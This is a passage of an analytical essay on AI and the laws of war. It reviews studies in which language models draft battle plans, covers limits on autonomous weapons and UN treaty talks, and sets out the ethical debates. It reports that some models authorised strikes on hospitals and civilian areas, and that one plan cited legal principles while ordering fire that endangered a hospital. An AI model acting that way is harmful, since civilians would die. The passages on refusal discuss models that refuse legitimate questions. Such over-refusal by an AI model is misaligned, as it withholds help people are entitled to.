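| Qwen3.5-4B | Small | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | Small | 35.0% | 1.5% |
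| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 per cent, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 per cent and restricted weapons 11 per cent. The commercial models made most of their errors in difficult cases, for instance by misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

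Small models matter because they can run on a laptop near the front, where a connection to a data centre may fail. Engineers compress them further by storing their internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues cut the precision from 16 bits to 4, Llama 3.2's compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. It lost about three-quarters of its compliance but only two-fifths of its score for tactical quality, and the other two small models showed the same pattern. An army that tests a model and then compresses it for use in the field therefore has to test it again.

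Li and colleagues also removed or contradicted some of the information in each scenario. They report the effect on tactical quality but not on compliance. Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 with 40 per cent of the information missing, to 0.52 with 60 per cent missing, and to 0.48 with 40 per cent contradictory. The plans also suggest a danger to civilians that these scores don't measure. When a scenario hid where civilians were but still gave the number of troops, models often just compared the two sides' troop numbers. The duty to verify targets would require them to ask for more information or become more cautious.

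Making models write out their reasoning before answering raised compliance slightly, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that could do this. Claude's violation rate fell by nearly a third, from 8.0 to 5.5 per cent, while the smallest Qwen model's fell proportionally less, from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything.

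### Legal words and dangerous plans

Listing constraints does not protect civilians if the plan then ignores them. In the scenario that Li and colleagues print in full, rebels hold a six-storey building whose collapse would crush part of a maternity hospital next door, where more than 800 wounded civilians and other non-combatants are sheltering. DeepSeek's plan discusses distinction and proportionality and forbids tanks to fire explosive shells at the building, but it also orders snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles. Li and colleagues point out that this could set off fuel and ammunition in the courtyard the building shares with the hospital.

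A reader needs some idea of the layout to notice this, and language models scored the plans. GPT-5.4, Claude and DeepSeek judged every plan, including their own, using checklists written by three experts in military law, and a majority decided whether each plan complied. In a trial on 27 scenarios, Claude's verdict matched the human experts' in 25, and both of its mistakes were missed violations. The checklists clearly helped, because without them Claude matched the experts in only 21. But two errors in 27 is about 7 per cent, close to Claude's own violation rate of 8 per cent, so the differences between the best models may come partly from the judging.

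A larger problem is that the checklists require a judge to rule on proportionality, which has no agreed answer in most cases. The officers and academics, for example, disagreed about bombing a headquarters. Disproportionate force is also the largest category of violation in the results. Some of those plans were surely excessive by any standard. For the rest, the score measures agreement with the people who wrote the checklist, and three other experts might have produced a different ranking.

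The tactical score can also conflict with the legal one. DeepSeek's plan required soldiers to see a hostile act before shooting at an armed person, because some of the rebels were children. Li and colleagues criticise this rule as "paralyzing" and say it would get soldiers killed. They may be right about the danger, but Kasher and Yadlin disagreed with Margalit and Walzer about how much danger soldiers should accept, and marking the rule down as a tactical error means taking a side in that dispute.

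This scenario explicitly asks the model to address humanitarian law, whereas Drinkall's instructions never mentioned it. The compliance figures may therefore show how models behave when reminded of the law, and a hurried officer might not remind them.

### Refusal is not compliance

Some researchers test a model by asking it to help with a war crime. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 prompts that request violations of customary humanitarian law, and counted a refusal as the correct response. Most of the eight models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025).

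GPT-4o also did well in a newer test of legal knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned American military rules into 519 multiple-choice questions and put them to 21 models, and GPT-4o tied for first place with 95.4 per cent. Yet in Drinkall's simulations it bombed civilian targets about a third of the time. The versions of GPT-4o may have differed, but a difference between the tasks could explain the results. Mavi and colleagues wrote prompts that request a crime, whereas the simulations only ask the model to act for a country at war. The model itself proposes bombing the hospital, so a filter for criminal requests would not be triggered.

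The multiple-choice questions are easier still. One describes a strike that would kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage and asks what limits it. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. The question doesn't ask whether 15 deaths would be excessive, so it avoids the disagreement among experts. Another is about a general's financial disclosure forms and has nothing to do with civilians. Johns and colleagues warn that a strong result does not show that a model is ready for autonomous use.

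They also count every refusal as a failure, because all their questions are legitimate. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on the prompts from Mavi and colleagues and zero on these questions, but it would not necessarily protect anyone. If an officer asks which fuse would spare the flats beside a target and the model refuses to discuss bombs, he may use the fuse he already has.

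Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, those that refused more often also tended to comply better, with a correlation of about 0.7, so their table doesn't support their conclusion that refusal and compliance are completely decoupled. The small models refused least and complied worst, probably because large commercial models have more safety training of every kind. Among the three commercial models, however, GPT-5.4 refused most often and Claude complied best, so a buyer could not use one figure in place of the other. If each refusal counted as a failure to produce a lawful plan, GPT-5.4 would fall from 88.5 to about 72 per cent, behind DeepSeek at about 79.

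The refusals also showed a weakness in the scenarios. All three commercial models refused those based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, even though the researchers had removed the names. The models may have recognised the wars, and if so, they may also have had information about how other battles turned out and what critics later said about them.

### The models that armies use

Newer models have replaced all three that Drinkall tested, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the commercial models that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues say they tested every model in January and February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.4, one of those models, in March. *ARMOR 2025* appeared in May 2026 but covers mostly older or smaller models. The high compliance scores in the later study do not prove that models improved after Drinkall's simulations, since the two tests used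 different tasks.

Armies may also use versions that the public cannot test. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, which the American company Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3 for military planning. Its training and instructions differ from those of the public model, and any limits the company sets on military use may differ too. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks would persist in such versions, but adaptation could make a model's behaviour better or worse. Military lawyers could train it on difficult cases until it made fewer mistakes. Developers could instead concentrate on making it answer everything. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues for military models that never refuse. Finding out how adaptation has changed a model would require testing the adapted version with the instructions and data that officers will give it.

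### Filling and emptying the hospital

In a simulated war, a bad result is more informative than a good one. A model that authorises a strike on a hospital, despite having information that it is a hospital, has shown that it can do so, which gives an army a reason not to rely on it. But a model that gets through 30 simulations without striking a civilian target might still strike one in almost 10 per cent of further simulations, even if they are all of the same kind.

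A clean record also doesn't show why the model avoided harming civilians. It might avoid hospitals because of the people inside, or only because the word "hospital" often appears near condemnation in the text it learned from. Testers could tell which by running the same scenario several times, changing only the number of civilians or the type of building. The building next to the rebels might be a hospital with 800 patients, then eight, then none, and in another version the same 800 people might shelter in a warehouse. If the model takes as few precautions around a full warehouse as around an empty one, the people inside did not affect its plan, even if it cites many legal principles.

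A model could pass this test by becoming more careful as the number of civilians rose, so the test doesn't need an agreed figure for how many deaths are too many. Statman and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether officers responded to the value of a target. A model that passed might still not be careful enough, and people who can defend a limit would have to decide that.

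## Limiting where and against what a machine may attack

An army can also restrict a machine to situations that do not require hard judgements about civilians. If no civilians are near a weapon, it hardly matters that the weapon cannot recognise them or judge how many of their deaths would be excessive. Several proposals therefore limit where a machine may operate, what it may attack or how long it may search. Each relies on an assumption about the battlefield that may become false after launch.

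### Places without civilians

Zając points out that an attack needs a proportionality judgement only if it could harm civilians or civilian objects nearby and precautions cannot remove that danger. He thinks most targets at sea and almost all in the air raise no such problem, nor do targets in parts of deserts, jungles and polar regions. Elsewhere, commanders could define an area and a period in which no civilians would be present. An aircraft could fly autonomously there but have a human pilot for missions near towns.

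Amoroso objects that these restrictions would make an autonomous weapon pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that military planners care most about controlling the air and the sea, where the restrictions would barely hinder them.

Under this proposal civilians are safe because they are somewhere else, so their safety doesn't depend on a classifier. But it lasts only while the area stays empty. Suppose a commander confirms at dawn that a stretch of desert holds no civilians, and releases a weapon that attacks any vehicle there. If civilian vehicles enter independently, at an average rate of one every 48 hours, the chance that at least one has entered after *t* hours is

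$$1 - e^{-t/48}$$

or about 12 per cent after six hours and 39 per cent after a day. When a family drives in, the machine cannot recognise them, because its designers relied on nobody being there. The real risk may be higher, since people who flee a battle often take the emptiest road. The commander could recall the weapon if someone were watching the road and the radio link still worked.

Declaring an area closed does not empty it either. As Margalit and Walzer said of warnings, some people always stay behind, and they are still civilians. There are civilians in the air, too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

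An area without civilians may still contain other non-combatants. A wounded soldier lying in the desert is hors de combat, but a machine that attacks anything warm within the boundary will kill him.

### A judgement with an expiry time

Where civilians may be present, Zając wants a commander to judge proportionality before launch and set a limit on civilian deaths, with an expiry time. He would leave the most important targets to generals, but let colonels or majors judge lesser ones.

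Suppose that at eight in the morning a colonel authorises a noon strike on a railway bridge. She accepts up to five civilian deaths because an ammunition train should be crossing then. At ten the enemy reroutes the train. If the weapon cannot receive messages, it will still bomb the bridge at noon and may kill five civilians for very little military gain, even if it estimates the deaths perfectly.

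Zając answers that a pilot out of radio contact would make the same mistake, and that the machine's strike would be no more criminal than the pilot's. This is right when the mistake is about facts that neither could observe. But a pilot might see that the bridge had already collapsed, and Article 57 would then require him to break off the attack. A machine that checks only the expected deaths would still attack. Its designers could reduce this difference by making it also check visible conditions, such as whether the bridge is still standing.

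With a single expiry time, the judgement also counts as fully valid until the last minute. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that the bridge loses its military value. The chance that it still has that value is 74 per cent after six hours and 29 per cent after 24. If five deaths would be acceptable for a bridge that certainly had military value, the limit should fall to about 3.7 after six hours and 1.5 after 24. Software could easily make this adjustment, but somebody would have to estimate the hourly risk, which can be much higher for a fortified building than for a rail link.

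### Machines that attack only machines

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, proposed in the 2000s that an autonomous weapon should be able to destroy a tank or a rifle without human approval, but should need a human's permission to attack the person using it. The weapon might first use non-lethal means to make people abandon their arms, then destroy the arms.

Canning's rule replaces a difficult classification with an easier one, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant. It works less well for small weapons. A missile aimed at a rifle kills whoever is holding it. The attack would pass the test for using a death as a means, because the missile would destroy the rifle even if nobody held it. But if the holder is a herder guarding his goats, he is a civilian, and his rifle is not a military objective. The machine therefore still has to classify the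 person before it may attack the rifle, which is the task Canning wanted to avoid.

Vehicles carry people the machine cannot see. Suppose five of an army's 100 trucks are taking prisoners of war to the rear, with 12 prisoners in each, and the other 95 carry ammunition. An enemy weapon that attacks 20 of the trucks at random will hit, on average, one that carries prisoners from the weapon's own side. The legal proportionality test, which on Zając's account covers only civilians, would not count those 12 deaths.

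The ICRC proposes a narrower rule that would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. It would exclude objects that become targets only through their use, location or purpose, including the bus that carried soldiers and then returned to civilian service, Zając's rail link and most buildings. The rule makes a weapon much less likely to strike an object that is civilian at the time, but it provides no information about who is inside a tank or living next to it.

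### Machines that can only refuse

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, researchers in Australia, propose what they call minimally just AI. A person selects the target, and the weapon can only abort the attack, which it does if it detects a clear sign that the attack is forbidden, such as a red cross or a surrender. This design needs only prohibitions, whereas Arkin's ethical governor also needs rules about when to fire.

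The advantage is that the weapon's errors do less harm. If it fails to detect a red cross, the people in the hospital are no worse off than they would be with an ordinary missile, and if it detects one that isn't there, the army loses a target.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned strikes are aimed by mistake at protected places, and that ten of those places display a sign the weapon can recognise. If the weapon detects nine of the ten signs, it prevents nine unlawful strikes. If it also wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 980 lawful strikes, the army loses about ten of them. Most people would think that a good trade, but 11 mistaken strikes still go ahead, ten on the unmarked places and one on the place whose sign the weapon missed.

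The school in Minab had a playground and sports markings but no red cross, so a weapon that checked only for red crosses would not have stopped. One that could recognise a playground from the air might have turned away, if its camera was good enough. But most homes have no protective sign of any kind.

Planners may also become less careful if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes, as some officers reportedly did with Maven. If the number of mistaken targets rose from 20 to 35 and the weapon still caught 45 per cent of them, about 19 mistaken strikes would go ahead, almost as many as if planners had stayed careful and the weapon had refused none.

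An enemy can abuse protective signs, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. This is unlawful, but a machine that always refuses to attack marked vehicles cannot respond to it. An army that loses enough targets this way will want to switch the refusals off, which would endanger real ambulances. A better response is to send each disputed case to a person, who could override the refusal only with evidence about that specific vehicle.

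False surrenders are easier to tolerate when the attacker is a robot, because waiting risks no soldier's life unless the robot is protecting someone. But a missile two seconds from its target cannot wait, so it needs somewhere safe to crash, and planners would have to choose that place before launch.

### Limits on time, area and number

Suppose an army releases a weapon to search for a mobile missile launcher within two kilometres of a crossroads. The weapon may search for 30 minutes and attack once. These limits leave less time for the situation to change and expose fewer people to the weapon's errors.

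If a weapon searches for launchers within a two-kilometre radius, and there are 100 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the area contains about 1,260 of them. If the weapon examines them all and mistakes one in 10,000 for a launcher, it will make 0.13 such mistakes on average. Doubling the radius to four kilometres quadruples the area and raises the average to 0.5. A commander who finds nothing in the smaller area may be tempted to enlarge it.

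Limiting each weapon to one attack caps the damage that weapon can do, but an army can still do more damage by using many of them. If it releases 200 of these weapons over separate areas of the smaller size, it should expect about 25 mistaken identifications. So the limit has to cover the whole operation as well as each weapon.

A time limit helps only if it is shorter than the time in which a target can change. Thirty minutes may be short enough for a warship, but soldiers can get off a bus in one minute. A geographic limit depends on the weapon's navigation. If the enemy jams its satellite signal, the weapon may leave its permitted area without detecting this, so it should stop attacking when it can't determine its position.

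The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons concluded in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The group finished its text three years later.

### The Red Cross and the Pentagon

The ICRC wants a treaty that turns several of these limits into law. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately anticipate and limit, and all autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for the ban on targeting people that covers any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only targets that are military objectives by nature.

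The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would pose no significant risk of unlawful killing. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians, and it mentions the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

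This ban would cover some cases where the danger to civilians is small, such as a sealed fortress with only soldiers inside. It would also rule out a future machine that identified fighters more accurately than soldiers do. But it would protect the wounded man in the desert, while a rule about civilian-free areas would not. Inspectors could also check a weapon's target profile more easily than a commander's claim that an area was free of civilians.

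The United States sets limits through Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest update to January 2023, and Sari (2026) still cites that version. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator.

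The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. It exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. It therefore treats attacks on objects more leniently than attacks on people, as Canning does, but it does not ban machines that select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

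### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The UN expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a set of non-binding "elements" for a possible agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted them.

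The Dutch ambassador who chaired the group summarised the text a few days later, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the text affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and it includes measures on accountability. He mentioned neither a ban on targeting people nor a restriction to military objectives by nature. A December 2025 draft included that restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

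The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also explained how the definition treats groups of targets before the group adopted the text. If personnel have identified a particular formation themselves, it counts as a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of objects and let the weapon choose among them, the weapon still falls within the definition. The definition therefore seems to treat two of Zając's proposals differently. A weapon that can only strike a target its commander has chosen may fall outside it, but a weapon operating under his price tags that searches a sector for any tank falls within it.

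States removed some safeguards during the final week. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among those that insisted on changes. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The ICRC had asked states to keep the requirements on predictability and reliability because they help enforce the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

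A smaller change may matter as much. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that it "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to guarantee. A manufacturer could satisfy the new wording with a clear manual, even if the officer who launches the weapon has never read it.

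### Why some states oppose binding rules

Russia told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to have large humanitarian advantages. It accepts human control, but wants each state to choose its own form of control.

Existing law applies, as Russia says, but it does not specify how long a weapon may search or whether it may search for people. Armies with very different practices can therefore all claim to comply. If autonomous weapons do turn out to spare civilians, that would be a reason to permit the ones that pass a test, but not to let every army decide for itself what counts as control.

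Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not want the elements to impose duties it had never accepted. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding agreement. It also wants to protect legitimate research, source code and training data, and denies that human control must be constant and direct. Limits on targets, areas and duration largely meet its concern about constant, direct control, because people can set them before launch and need not steer the weapon afterwards.

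The United States said in September that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It added that technology and military practice were changing quickly. WGCU reports that the United States later proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, and that Israel was also set to oppose binding rules. The request for time has some merit, since the group had met formally for only 30 days in three years. But Austria had already argued at the September meeting that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining issues.

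India took a position between these camps. It praised the elements but asked for more discussion, and it warned against stigmatising new technology or ignoring the different threats states face.

### Two more years

The Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and finished early the next morning. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single country can block them.

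The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee a month earlier.

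States that want stricter rules could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. They would then not need Russia's or America's consent to include the ban on targeting people. South Africa warned in September against moving the talks, because the convention brings together states with different military capabilities and security interests. A separate treaty would not bind states that refused to join, possibly including the heaviest users of autonomous weapons. It could still influence them. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles.

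## Whether a lawful machine can still wrong the people it kills

The ICRC's proposed ban on machines that target people would apply even to one that identified fighters more accurately than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks armies may be morally obliged to use such a machine because it would save non-combatants. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he compares this obligation with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided bombs. Other writers think the machine would wrong its victims even if it obeyed the law better than any army has.

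### Arkin's case against soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons why robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors, and it feels no fear or anger. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit under stress of fitting new information into an existing belief, which he thinks contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their abuses.

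Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect, only better than soldiers. His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which an army mental health team carried out in August and September 2006:

- 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.
- 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.
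- About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

The figures are disturbing, but we can learn little from them about unlawful killing. Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that mistreatment meant stealing, damaging property needlessly, or hitting or kicking someone. The statement about dignity began with "all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. Some soldiers may therefore have rejected it because they made exceptions for people they suspected of helping insurgents. The army's acting surgeon general said that good leadership had stopped soldiers from acting on such thoughts, which is hard to reconcile with the one in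 ten who admitted mistreating people.

Soldiers can also improve. After the survey, an American division in Iraq gave its troops 60 to 90 minutes of ethics training, in which officers discussed scenes from war films with them. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared anonymous answers from one brigade before and after the training. The share who admitted damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained comparison group, and soldiers who have discussed misconduct with their officers may be less willing to admit it, even in an anonymous survey about three months later. But if even half of the improvement was real, a short course achieved much of what Arkin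 wants from robots.

Anger also explains only some civilian deaths. The reviewers who approved the strike on the school in Minab were apparently calm, and a robot given the same wrong label would have made the same mistake.

### The machine is still imaginary

Arkin openly compares soldiers' recorded faults with virtues that a future robot might have. He lists telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remain, and supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he estimated that ethical software might be feasible in battle in "a decade or two". Hardware may arrive sooner. Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* cites a report that an American company planned to test robot soldiers at the front within months, though being able to carry a rifle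 across a field does not show that a robot can recognise a surrender.

Most of Arkin's six reasons also apply to a robot that a person controls from a distance. It can carry better sensors and record abuses, and its operator is in no danger and can wait. Comparing an autonomous robot only with a frightened infantryman therefore exaggerates what autonomy adds. Arkin could fairly reply that remote operators have also wrongly killed civilians and that distance can numb them, but he would need evidence about drone crews, and his survey covered ground troops.

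Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, objects to judging machines by how well human soldiers usually perform. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that others usually kill three. We may demand full compliance from each soldier, even though soldiers rarely achieve it. Sparrow concludes that deploying a machine we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

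He is right about the soldier, but a commander choosing between a brigade and a machine can predict that some of her 3,500 soldiers will do wrong, although she doesn't know which. If foreseeable violations ruled out the machine, they would rule out the brigade too. Sparrow's standard does require a designer who knows how to remove a fault to remove it, even if the machine already does better than soldiers.

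### Dignity and a human decision

Suppose now that engineers have built Arkin's machine and it works. Heyns (2017), a South African law professor who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, calls what it does "death by algorithm". Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of due process: before anyone takes a life, a human being has to judge whether the killing is legitimate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

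1. A person is not an object, so nobody may kill her without treating her as a person.
2. Treating her as a person requires a human being to consider whether she should die.
3. If a machine chooses its target after launch, no human being considers this.
4. The killing therefore violates her dignity, even if she is a lawful target.

Heyns adds that the victim has no way "of appealing to the humanity of the enemy", even a futile one.

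The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied that people use the word "dignity" too loosely for it to settle the question, and doubted that it makes a difference to the victim whether the aircraft that bombs him has a pilot. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, partly agrees. She says they are against human dignity in several senses, but that other weapons are too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

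Although dignity is a vague term, the numbered argument can be tested without defining it. The problem is the second premise. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not consider whether each man in it should die, and usually does not know who they are. If the premise is true, much lawful killing by humans violates dignity. Heyns's supporters could accept that, but their objection would then be to modern war rather than to machines. They could instead weaken the premise to require only that somebody consider the circumstances of the attack, not each individual. The artillery officer would then meet the requirement, but so would a commander who has studied a small area and releases an autonomous weapon there for half an hour.

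The argument about appealing to an enemy's humanity is more persuasive at close range. Walzer collected stories of soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy they were legally allowed to kill. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire because the man running in front of him was holding up his trousers. A machine that applied the law perfectly would have shot him. The poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man. Such mercy is real but unreliable, and a man about to be hit by a missile can't appeal to anyone, whether or not a person launched it.

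### Respect between persons

Sparrow builds a similar objection on the work of the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we do intentionally to a person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". On this view, distinguishing combatants from civilians is a way of respecting people, since the attacker acknowledges that a potential target may have a right not to be attacked. This respect is a relation between persons, and a machine is not a person, so if a machine chooses whom to kill, nobody stands in that relation to the victim.

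Sparrow acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which treats the robot as the killer. One could equally regard the robot as a tool of the officer who launched it, so that the relation is between the officer and the victims. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know whom he will kill, and someone who lays a mine can't know, because it kills whoever steps on it. If people can use these weapons and still respect those they kill, it seems they can do so with a robot too.

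Mines are a more useful comparison than missiles, because an officer chooses where and when a missile lands, while the user of an autonomous weapon may know neither. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but largely because the mines go on killing civilians long after a war. The ban is therefore weak evidence that killing an unknown person is disrespectful in itself.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar who rejects objections based on the machine not being human, says that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only carry out rules that people programmed. This description is too simple for a system that learned its targets from examples, because no programmer wrote the rule it follows. Sparrow points out that the more a weapon's makers praise its independent judgement, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits an officer's intention. Schwarz and Renic answered Heller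 in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), and he published a rejoinder that year.

Sparrow's final position assumes only that a robot is a means of killing. What counts as respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses, and societies differ about what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin. If so, sending one is disrespectful, whatever the officer who sends it intends. Sparrow admits that this position is much weaker than critics would like, but considers it enough to justify a treaty.

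The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied to Sparrow in a paper with the same main title as his, *Robots and Respect* (2016). They call the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also suggest that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is consistent with respect. That seems right about the civilians, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who is concerned with respect for the enemy. An enemy soldier gains nothing when a robot spares civilians nearby. Still, a convention about how to kill soldiers is a poor reason to let more civilians die, particularly since conventions can change.

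### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins have also criticized these weapons. With Bradley Strawser, they argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that a machine's decisions would be morally deficient even if they matched a good soldier's in every case.

Purves and colleagues ask us to imagine a racist who joins the army because a just war lets him kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Another soldier is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in killing but doesn't see harm to others as a reason to hold back. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, although neither breaks a rule. They conclude that acting well in war includes acting for the right reasons. Since a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, it resembles the sociopath, and there is something wrong with sending it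 if a decent soldier could go.

One reply is that the sociopath makes us uneasy because we don't trust him. A man who obeys the rules without caring about anyone may stop obeying when nobody is watching. If we assume he will always obey, some of the unease disappears. The rest seems to be a judgement about his character, and a lawful target probably has no complaint about the character of the man who shoots him. Human killers often lack good reasons too. Zając's gunner fires at a tank because he is afraid, or because it costs more than his missile.

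Acting on the objection could also mean more civilian deaths. Suppose a company of decent soldiers would kill 30 civilians in an operation, and a company of law-abiding sociopaths would kill 20. It would be strange to tell the families of the extra ten that the soldiers had better motives. Purves and colleagues claim only that the machine's decisions are deficient in one respect, so saving many lives could outweigh that deficiency. Their argument could still favor a person over a machine that performs equally well.

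### Cold killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) challenge Arkin's account of what goes wrong in war. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, though soldiers do also commit atrocities out of rage. Officials sorted people into categories, and the killers followed a procedure. Renic and Schwarz think that killing by category lies on a spectrum and that autonomous weapons push armies further along it, though they do not equate these weapons with genocide.

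They take their account of the process from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three things that weaken people's inhibitions against violence:

- Authorisation: someone in authority approves the violence, so the people who carry it out feel less need to judge it. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can acquire this authority because its users trust it and rarely understand it.
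- Routinisation: killing becomes a series of small technical tasks, with few moments at which anyone would ask whether to stop.
- Dehumanisation: the victims become entries in a category. It also affects the killers, who stop thinking of themselves as people who make choices.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) uses Kelman's terms to describe the risk that soldiers will lose their moral skills. Two of its examples come from American wars. In Vietnam, commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and a medic recalled "a real incentivizing of death". An intelligence source said that in the drone campaigns after 2001, analysts called a person they were tracking a "selector" and stopped using his name. President Obama said the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone it wasn't target practice.

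Humans did the killing in all these cases. The history shows that organisations can kill coldly with people in every position, but it doesn't show that replacing some of those people with machines makes it worse. Renic and Schwarz would say that a person in the chain can at least refuse, while a machine cannot. The officers who described Lavender could refuse, but by their own account they spent about 20 seconds on each name.

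The argument is stronger against the assumption that the machine will keep performing well. Arkin's machine passes its tests with a casualty limit of, say, two. If its ease of use leads commanders to attack more often and raise the limit to 15, civilians may be worse off than they were with angry soldiers, even though the software has not changed. Evidence could refute this prediction about armies. A commander relying on Arkin's argument would have to show that the whole force killed fewer civilians after adopting the machine, not just that the machine made fewer errors per attack.

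### The person in the sights and the person next door

Most of these objections concern the people the machine aims at. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, for instance, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask what difference it makes to a combatant whether a machine or a person kills him. Rebera and Wood, in *Virtues and Rules in War*, discuss another objection, that killing in war is fair only while both sides run risks. This too concerns belligerents, since civilians were never party to such a bargain.

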